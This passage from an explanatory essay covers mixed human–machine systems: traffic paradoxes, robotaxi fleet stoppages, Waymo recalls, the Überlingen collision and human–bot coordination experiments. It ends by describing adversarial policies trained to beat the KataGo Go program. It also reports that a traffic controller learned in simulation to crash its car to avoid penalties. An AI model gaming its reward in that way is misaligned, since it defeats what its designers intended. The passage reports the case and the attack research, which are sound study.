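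For example, 4,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. The northern route starts with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its narrow road. A bridge between the routes lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. With human drivers, crossing the bridge takes 4.5 minutes for every 100 cars using it. Automation reduces this to 2 minutes but does not speed up the narrow roads, where pedestrians limit the traffic.

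| | All human drivers | All automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars using the bridge | 500 | 1,000 |
| Time on the bridge | 22.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time on each narrow road | 22.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total journey on any route | 67.5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Nobody can save time by changing route, yet everyone arrives 2.5 minutes later than before. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. Mehr and Horowitz also proved that total delay never increases with the automation share if all traffic has the same start and destination and automation raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion. A planner who assigned routes to cars could also avoid the problem, but some passengers would have to accept a slower route for the benefit of others.

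### Crash risk at different automation shares

None of these flow results measures crashes. Steadier speeds and less hard braking plausibly prevent some rear-end collisions, but carrying more cars also creates more chances to crash. If flow rises from 1,800 to 4,500 cars an hour, the risk per car has to fall by 60% to keep crashes per hour the same.

The risk on a partly automated road depends on how people and machines deal with each other. Let *H* be the crash risk when two human drivers meet, *A* the risk when two automated cars meet, and *M* the risk when one of each meets. If cars meet at random, the average risk is

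**(1 − p)²H + 2p(1 − p)M + p²A**

When *p* is close to zero, almost every automated car meets only human drivers. The first automated cars therefore make the road safer only if *M* is lower than *H*. How safe automated cars are with each other does not matter yet. The table shows two invented cases, both with *H* = 10 and *A* = 2 crashes per million meetings.

| Automation share | Mixed meetings safer (M = 6) | Mixed meetings riskier (M = 12) |
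|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the riskier case, the road is more dangerous than an all-human one until a third of the cars are automated. This case could arise if human drivers misjudge when an automated car will brake. Crash rates per mile from robotaxi fleets help to estimate *M*, because most cars around robotaxis have human drivers, but they are of little use for estimating *A*.

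Estimates for higher shares of automated cars come mainly from simulations. Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou (2019), in *Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways*, found that near-collisions fell by 12–47% when a quarter of the cars were automated, 50–80% at half, 82–92% at three-quarters and 90–94% at full automation. On these figures, most of the safety gain comes before all cars are automated, unlike the gain from short gaps. But near-collisions in a simulation depend on its designers' assumptions about how people and machines drive. The simulation also leaves out the faults most likely to affect many automated cars at once, such as a bad software update.

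During simulated training for the I-24 cars, researchers rewarded an early version of one controller for saving fuel, and it learned to crash its car to avoid penalties. They found the problem long before the road test and changed the reward. A program that improves one measure of traffic can still do badly on another that its designers care about more.

Short gaps make shared faults more dangerous. At 30 metres a second, about 108 km/h, a gap of 0.8 seconds is 24 metres, including the length of a car. If the radio link failed just as the car ahead braked hard, a person who needed 1.5 seconds to react would travel 45 metres before touching the brake, so the people inside such cars could not serve as a backup in this kind of emergency. Human drivers elsewhere on the road might help without meaning to, because the longer gaps around them could stop a chain of collisions. When 90% of cars are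 automated, about one gap in five is still two seconds long. A fully automated road could have the same protection if every fifth car kept a two-second gap, but it would then carry about 3,500 cars an hour instead of 4,500.

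## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Most traffic experiments with automated cars use test vehicles or simulations, but robotaxis carry paying passengers every day, so they provide real crash rates. Waymo, the leading US operator, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But robotaxis have also failed in groups. Waymo's cars stopped nearly 1,600 times during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The stopped cars blocked people who could still drive, so human drivers were a weaker backup than they might seem.

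### The blackout in San Francisco

A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking turns. Waymo's cars follow the same rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

At some junctions, however, a car's software first asked a remote human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the assistant only advises the car, which still drives itself. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for a reply.

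At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the cars coped at first but delays grew as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. That is roughly 36 cars for each assistant.

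Some experts at first suspected that the blackout had also cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. Waymo has consistently blamed the backlog, including at a state regulator's conference in January, which Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered. A backlog is enough to explain long waits, but Waymo has not released the data needed to rule out a connection problem.

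### How the human check became a bottleneck

Such a queue can form suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each requests help at ten dark signals an hour, and the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving make only 600 requests an hour.

| Share of dark signals where a car asks | Requests per hour before a queue forms | Cars waiting at any time | Wait for an answer |
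|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 1,600 | 500 | 50 minutes |

At 5%, the staff have a third of their capacity to spare. If the cars request help twice as often, a quarter of the cars are stuck at any time.

On a normal day, one car might need help with a badly parked van and another with an unusual sign. These requests are largely independent, so a small team can handle a large fleet. During the blackout, hundreds of cars needed the same question answered at once. A human check works well for a single car, but the whole fleet was now relying on the same team.

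Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the software did what Waymo had designed it to do, but the design was also part of the problem, and Waymo has since changed it. Jain explained at the hearing that, in a regional outage, Waymo can now tell the whole fleet to cross dark junctions without asking (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

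This removes the queue but also the protection the check provided. If the software misjudges one kind of dark junction, no person will correct it, and every car may make the same mistake. The alternative is more staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

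### Stoppages, cars and blocked ambulances

Data that Waymo gave the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages, each of which lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, so there were about two stoppages per car on average. Some may have been ordinary waits in heavy traffic. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, treated the stoppages as a count of cars in its summary of the hearing, writing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", although Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city.

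People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

City staff trying to clear the cars called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, although a recent state law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests from its cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

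### Human drivers in the same streets

The dark traffic signals caused trouble for human drivers as well as robotaxis. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that the streets went into gridlock just as the lights went out. Police had to direct traffic at junctions, the city advised residents to stay at home, and two rail systems reduced service.

Human drivers had one clear advantage because they did not need anyone's permission to go. Drivers at different dark junctions could each look around, decide and move at the same time. Nobody seems to have measured how long human drivers stood still that evening, so it is impossible to say how much better they did. The best evidence is video, shown at the hearing, of fire engines and city buses stuck behind Waymo cars. The drivers of the fire engines and buses could have crossed the junction if the road had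 been clear.

The earlier example of 80 machines and 20 people assumed that a failed machine only stops contributing. On a road, a failed car also blocks traffic, so 20 working drivers are of little use as a reserve if the 80 stopped cars are in front of them. Recovery still needed people, because the fleet could not clear itself and tow-truck crews spent hours removing cars.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

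The stop in Wuhan seems to have begun inside the robotaxi system, and police reported a suspected "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) reported that police started receiving calls at 8:57 pm about cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, blocking the roads. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters. Passengers could open the doors, and police reported no injuries.

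凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026; roughly, *One hundred days after the Wuhan stoppage*) attributes the stoppage more specifically to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Some of the cars behind them couldn't avoid a collision. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and neither the emergency button nor the screen in the back brought effective help. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost connection is the most likely explanation but remains unconfirmed.

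Stopping is a sensible response when one car has a problem, because other drivers can go round it, but 100 cars stopping on main roads at the same moment create a new danger. A draft national standard in China, finished in June, would require cars to use their onboard systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help.

Wuhan's robotaxis were out of service for far longer than they blocked its roads. Apollo Go suspended its service the next day and returned only in August, in a few outlying districts. By then China had resumed authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Wuhan still had taxis with human drivers during those months, but a city that relied on a single robotaxi fleet would have had no taxis.

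The third case had an outside cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) cites an NBC Bay Area report that several ran out of charge and crews towed them away. There seems to be no official count. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, one for two hours, so the cars' software may have had little to do with most of the delay.

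| Event | What started it | Why many cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | A power cut | All cars sent their questions to the same small staff |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspected system failure, probably a lost cloud connection | All cars had the same rule to stop in place |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Crowds leaving a fireworks display | A traffic jam, and for several cars an empty battery |

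Splitting the robotaxis among several companies would probably have contained the Wuhan failure, because other companies' cars would not have used Baidu's cloud platform. It would have helped less in the December blackout, because every company's cars would have met the same dark traffic signals and each company's staff could have been overwhelmed.

### Crashes per mile

These failures have to be weighed against the crashes robotaxis avoid every day. Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026.

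| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates come from police records of passenger cars in the same cities. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the difference in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

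The percentage for serious crashes comes from comparing about 3 crashes involving Waymo's cars with the about 58 that human drivers would have had. The gap is far too large to be luck, but the percentage is imprecise because a couple more crashes would change it noticeably.

An obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. From the reports that companies must file, its researchers kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

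The results varied more between cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures show how much the result depends on the comparison used. They don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts for the parts of the city its cars use.

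IIHS criticized the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors, and Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe robotaxis are in general.

Because robotaxis mostly share the road with human drivers, these rates suggest that even the first few automated cars make a road safer. Mixing the two may still cause some problems. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% below the human rate, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% below. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

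The rates also leave out the harm that joint failures cause. Waymo counts only crashes in which one of its cars hits something or is hit. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, the patient's injuries do not appear in these figures.

### One fault and one repair for the whole fleet

A software update in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other vehicles would do. As a side effect, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 3,067 cars with the faulty software. Waymo corrected the software in all of them between 5 and 17 November, faster than any training course could change the habits of as many human drivers.

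A single car's mistake can also change how a whole fleet operates. After an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company changed its fleet's operations that same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

But a fast repair may not work. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether Waymo's school-bus fix had failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

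Freeway construction zones caused a similar problem twice in one year. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. The software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided in June to recall 3,871 cars and had updated them all by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

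*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic, a fault Waymo had corrected by 6 November. The other was for closed lanes, and Waymo's remedy is to keep every car off the freeway until it finds a better solution.

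The crash rates exclude freeways, so they cannot show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers there despite these incidents.

### The price of keeping human drivers

Keeping human drivers on city streets as a backup leads to more crashes, and crash rates help to estimate how many. Suppose a city's taxis drive 100 million miles a year, and people drive a fifth of those miles. If these drivers crash as often as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, the city would have about 62 more injury crashes a year than if robotaxis drove every mile, including about four serious ones. The increase would be smaller if the city kept only its best drivers, since the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted.

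Waymo's rates imply that its cars have avoided about 30 serious crashes in the Bay Area so far. A single incident in which the cars stopped together could cancel this benefit if it delayed ambulances in an earthquake and 30 people died or were seriously injured as a result. The reported harm from the December blackout was far smaller, and people would also block roads in an earthquake, but Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow". Robotaxis that can clear the road without remote help would do more to prevent such a disaster than human taxi drivers, who could do little while stuck behind the stopped robotaxis.

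Human drivers are more valuable when a fleet has to stay off the road for weeks or months. California could ban Waymo from its freeways at short notice because people still drove on them. If one company's cars were the only traffic, the state would have to either tolerate a known danger or close the freeways.

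## The Überlingen air collision and experiments that mix people with bots

People and machines can endanger each other even when both are working. On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that the collision warning systems had malfunctioned (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The warning systems had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a human controller told the first crew to descend, and it obeyed him.

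### How the warning systems choose a manoeuvre

The Tupolev passenger jet was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing had only two pilots on board and was flying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and they were closing at about 365 metres a second. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without any equipment on the ground:

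1. The computer sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies.
2. Every second, it recalculates how long it will be until the aircraft are closest. At high altitude, a spoken warning of "traffic" follows when less than 48 seconds remain.
3. At 35 seconds, the computers on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.
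4. The pilots switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the computers instructed it to descend and the Tupolev to climb, so that their paths wouldn't cross. If the Tupolev had been lower, its instruction would probably have matched the controller's.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear the traffic warning. |
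| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend. In the same second, its TCAS issues "climb" and the Boeing's issues "descend". |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
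| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but he had no official role on that flight. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

### Either source alone would have kept the aircraft apart

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The controller's order came too late to keep the required distance, but it would probably have prevented the collision too if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when the paths crossed, so the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

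| Tupolev | Boeing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Stays level | Passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Climbs, as TCAS instructed | Descends, as TCAS instructed | Passes safely above |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Descends, as TCAS instructed | Collision |

Neither the controller nor the TCAS computers had the information needed to detect that their instructions conflicted. TCAS did not transmit its instructions to the ground, and the computers received no data about the controller's order. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent clearly eight seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to another screen to guide a delayed Airbus.

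TCAS could reverse an instruction if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost together, so they never met that condition. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the Boeing's instruction in time, but it was not yet in use.

The controller was also working without most of his usual support. The only other controller on the night shift was resting, as managers had allowed for years, and the remaining assistant was not qualified to direct aircraft. Maintenance that night had removed several safeguards at once. It had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision, and it had cut the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar and tried eleven times to reach Zurich.

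### Giving the machine priority

The crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's operations manual called the controller's instructions the most important protection against a collision, although it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to TCAS instructions. The Boeing's operator clearly put TCAS first. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that the investigators concluded each crew was following the procedures it had been trained in.

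Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, had let pilots use their own judgement. Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now give TCAS priority.

A rule that crews must always obey the controller over TCAS would also have removed the conflict. But TCAS issues an instruction only when other safeguards have failed to keep aircraft apart, which is when the controller is most likely to have missed something. TCAS also coordinates both aircraft at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew at a time.

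Airbus has since automated the manoeuvre, starting with the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it can fly the TCAS instruction while the pilots monitor it. This saves time, since the Boeing's captain needed 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. The system might not have saved the Tupolev, because its crew had already switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to follow the controller's instruction.

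Controllers were still needed under the new rule, because an aircraft usually carries only one TCAS unit and airlines could keep flying it for up to ten days after that unit failed. The rule settled in advance whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS in the last seconds before a possible collision. This removed the dangerous part of mixing people and machines while keeping both in the system.

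### Three bots among twenty players

The crews' differing responses at Überlingen were fatal because both crews had to act on the same plan. In other problems, a member who behaves differently can help a group. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested this with 4,000 people recruited online.

Each game had 20 players in a network. A player could choose green, orange or purple at any time and saw only the colours of directly connected neighbours. The group had five minutes to get every pair of neighbours onto different colours, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner. Every network had at least one solution.

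A group can get stuck even if each player acts sensibly. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange and one purple neighbour, so switching would only replace one clash with another, and neither has a reason to move. But if Anna switches to orange anyway, she clashes with her orange neighbour, Carla. If Carla's other neighbours are all green, Carla can then switch to purple, and no clashes remain.

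In most games, bots replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours, keeping its current colour in a tie. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots held the most connected positions, the least connected, or random ones.

People playing without bots solved 67% of their games, with a median time of 232 seconds. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the paper's supplement, gives the results for each kind of bot. The table shows the share of games solved and the median time, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds.

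| Position of the three bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connections | 60%, 171 s | **85%, 103 s** | 50%, 298 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |
| Fewest connections | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |

Slightly random bots in central positions cut the median time by more than half. They were the only bots that made a statistically clear difference. Games with poorly connected bots that chose randomly 30% of the time had an even lower median, but 6 of the 20 remained unsolved, and the overall result could be due to chance.

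Seven of the nine mixtures solved a smaller share of games than people did alone. With only 20 games per mixture, none of these differences is statistically clear, but they are a good reason not to treat the experiment as evidence that adding bots generally helps.

The amount of randomness in the bots' choices mattered because it also affected how people behaved. Bots that never acted at random made the people around them more predictable, and the group stayed stuck for longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. At 10%, the bots made well-connected people more willing to try something new and people at the edges steadier. Clashes that no sensible move could resolve became shorter, even between people with no bot as a neighbour.

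People playing without bots made such apparently bad moves about 4% of the time. Bots with 10% random choices made them at most 7% of the time, because a third of their random picks landed on the colour they already had. So the bots could behave much like people and still help, by adding a little more useful variety where it had the most effect.

The bots helped most in networks with few solutions. The researchers also tried fixing the colours of three central players to match a known solution, which requires knowing the entire network in advance. Groups then solved 90% of games, not significantly more than with the slightly random bots, which had only local information.

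The experiment had no groups made only of bots, so it can't show that the mixture was better than full automation. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) found that randomness helps artificial agents with the same kind of problem. The benefit may therefore come from the random choices, whether people or bots make them.

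Players were more satisfied with bot neighbours that never acted at random, although those bots helped the group less. A manager who chose bots by how much people liked them would probably have picked the less helpful ones.

### When people know who the bots are

The players in the main experiment did not know that some of their neighbours were bots. Shirado and Christakis recruited another 340 people and labelled the bots for them. These games took longer, about 153 seconds instead of 103, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 games in each condition, the labels could still have a moderate effect.

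Telling people whether a partner is a bot seems to matter more when a player can gain by letting others down. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. The researchers varied both whether the partner was a bot and what they told participants about it. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were dealing with a bot. In the colouring game, nobody gains from a clash, so players have less reason to treat a bot differently.

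Bots can also promote cooperation by changing who deals with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran a game in which players could pay to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but when bots intervened in people's choice of partners, it rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that even a single openly identified bot promoted cooperation by suggesting the exclusion of people who did not cooperate and links between those who did.

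### Bots trained for a slightly different game

*Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) describes the game mentioned earlier, in which mixed groups did worst. Thirty players, ten in each of three colours, swapped places with neighbours in a network, trying to bring players of the same colour together. They could see their neighbours' colours and group sizes, but not the whole network.

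A colour earned 5 points for a connected group of at least six, another 7 for a group of nine or ten, and 4 more for each other colour that reached nine. A team could therefore earn the maximum of 20 points only if the other teams also succeeded. Teams lost the points if a group broke up.

| Players | Games | Result within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 4 | Maximum points in every game |
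| 30 bots | 100 simulated | Better than both mixtures, but below the people |
| 15 people and 15 bots, with one all-human and one all-bot team | 4 | Worse than either pure group |
| 15 people and 15 bots, split equally within every team | 5 | Lowest average |

Takko and colleagues had expected the mixtures to finish faster because the bots would move more. The bots did move more, but their extra movement caused the problem. The researchers had fitted the bots to people's choices in an earlier game, which rewarded building the largest possible groups. In the new game, players often did better to stop at six or nine. Bots kept requesting swaps and broke up groups that were already earning points. If one player leaves a group of six, its colour immediately loses 5 points.

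Mixed games averaged almost 90 swap requests, compared with 61 in both the all-human and all-bot games. People adjusted by accepting more swaps, but the bots followed a fixed strategy and had no memory of earlier rounds. In the unmixed games, players could work together because the bots shared a strategy and the people understood the new rewards. In a mixed game, people trying to protect their points had to deal with bots still working towards the old goal.

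This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The experiment involved only 30 volunteers and 13 games with people. The same volunteers played the all-human games first and the mixed games afterwards, in a four-hour session. Fatigue could have lowered the mixed scores, although practice should have raised them. The all-bot games were simulations.

Takko and colleagues cite a study by Carroll and colleagues (2019) of a cooperative video game, in which agents that worked well with each other did worse with people unless they had been trained for human partners. Bots trained for the right goal and for human partners might have done much better in the group-formation game. The game's result is therefore stronger evidence against putting machines among people without retraining them than it is evidence that mixed groups coordinate badly in general.

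### Driving assistance that stopped people taking turns

Machines can affect a group without being separate members of it. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) in which pairs of people drove robot cars remotely and repeatedly had to decide who would give way. Both lose if neither yields, but each would rather go first. People can solve this by taking turns, since a driver who yields now can expect the other to yield next time.

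The researchers gave some pairs of drivers automatic braking and others automatic steering. Braking assistance made people more willing to give way. Steering assistance prevented turn-taking from developing, and the effect continued after the researchers switched the assistance off. Letting the drivers send messages didn't solve the problem, because people with steering assistance rarely sent any.

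This is probably because a car that steers out of the way makes part of the decision about who goes first, which a car that only brakes leaves to the driver. Drivers who can rely on the car to avoid a crash have less need to give way. It is also harder to return a favour when nobody knows whether the person or the software did it.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 120 pairs of people, who drove either physical robot cars or virtual ones, with or without automatic steering. Physical cars and automatic steering both improved people's performance, but physical cars did so by encouraging give-and-take, while automatic steering made people concentrate on their own results. A measure of individual performance could therefore improve even as people lose the habit of give-and-take, which helps them handle unfamiliar conflicts.

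This matters if people are kept as a backup for the software. Drivers may keep their technical skill but lose the habit of making room for each other. If the software then fails, they might each drive well but coordinate worse as a group than drivers who had never used it.

Agents built on language models might avoid some of these problems because they can explain what they intend to do. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to work on advertisements with either another person or one of these agents. Pairs with an agent produced more per human worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images. The two groups' advertisements performed about equally well.

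Some of the gain in output per worker comes from counting only one human worker in a mixed pair. The experiment had no teams of two AI agents, so it does not show whether the people improved on what AI would have produced alone. Mistakes are also easier to correct when writing an advertisement than when avoiding a collision, because a team can discuss a misunderstanding and try again.

### When a mixture is worse than either pure population

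The earlier formula for crash risk on partly automated roads applies to systems whose members meet in pairs. It implies that some mix of people and machines is riskier than either pure population if and only if meetings between a person and a machine are riskier than both meetings between two people and meetings between two machines.

The same calculation applies if members differ in whose instructions they follow. Suppose two aircraft on a collision course have a 2% chance of colliding if both crews follow controllers, a 1% chance if both follow TCAS, and a 50% chance if one crew follows controllers and the other follows TCAS. These invented figures illustrate how much a common rule can matter.

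| Share of crews that follow TCAS | Average chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 90% | 9.8% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

TCAS is twice as safe as the controllers in this example, yet switching to it brings no benefit until about 99% of crews follow it. A gradual switch would be dangerous for most of its duration. Changing every airline's rule on the same day would be safer, even if that meant waiting for the slowest airlines.

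The danger would be much smaller if each crew could see early which rule the other was following, or had time to correct a mistake. At Überlingen, only 36 seconds passed between the first TCAS instructions and the collision. Players in the colouring game had five minutes, could see their neighbours' choices and could change their own as often as they liked. An odd move by a bot delayed them by a few seconds and sometimes helped them reach a solution.

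The formula also assumes that the number of machines doesn't affect how people treat each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily true, because people's experience with machines can change how they behave towards other people. In the colouring game, this helped even players who had no contact with a bot. In the driving game, it caused harm that continued after the machine was no longer involved, so removing the machines from a mixed population may not return people to their earlier behaviour.

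## Go programs beaten by a trick that fails against amateurs

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also look for weaknesses on purpose. In the board game Go, researchers trained a program that beat one of the world's strongest programs in 97% of games but lost to human beginners. With some adjustment, its method also worked against other teams' programs. People can therefore resist an attack that defeats machines, but adding people doesn't necessarily make a population harder to exploit, because they have weaknesses of their own. Simulated AI traders have learned to profit from one of them.

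### A ring of stones that looks safe

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

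In this trick, the attacker places some stones, lets the program surround them with a ring of its own stones, and then surrounds that ring from outside. The program usually has many chances to save the ring by capturing the stones in the middle or breaking through the outer circle. But it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the whole ring and the game.

The main target was KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any person. In games it lost to the trick, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the preceding move.

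### Training an opponent for one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the attacker as follows:

1. The attacker started with random play and faced a fixed copy of KataGo. Only the attacker learned from the games.
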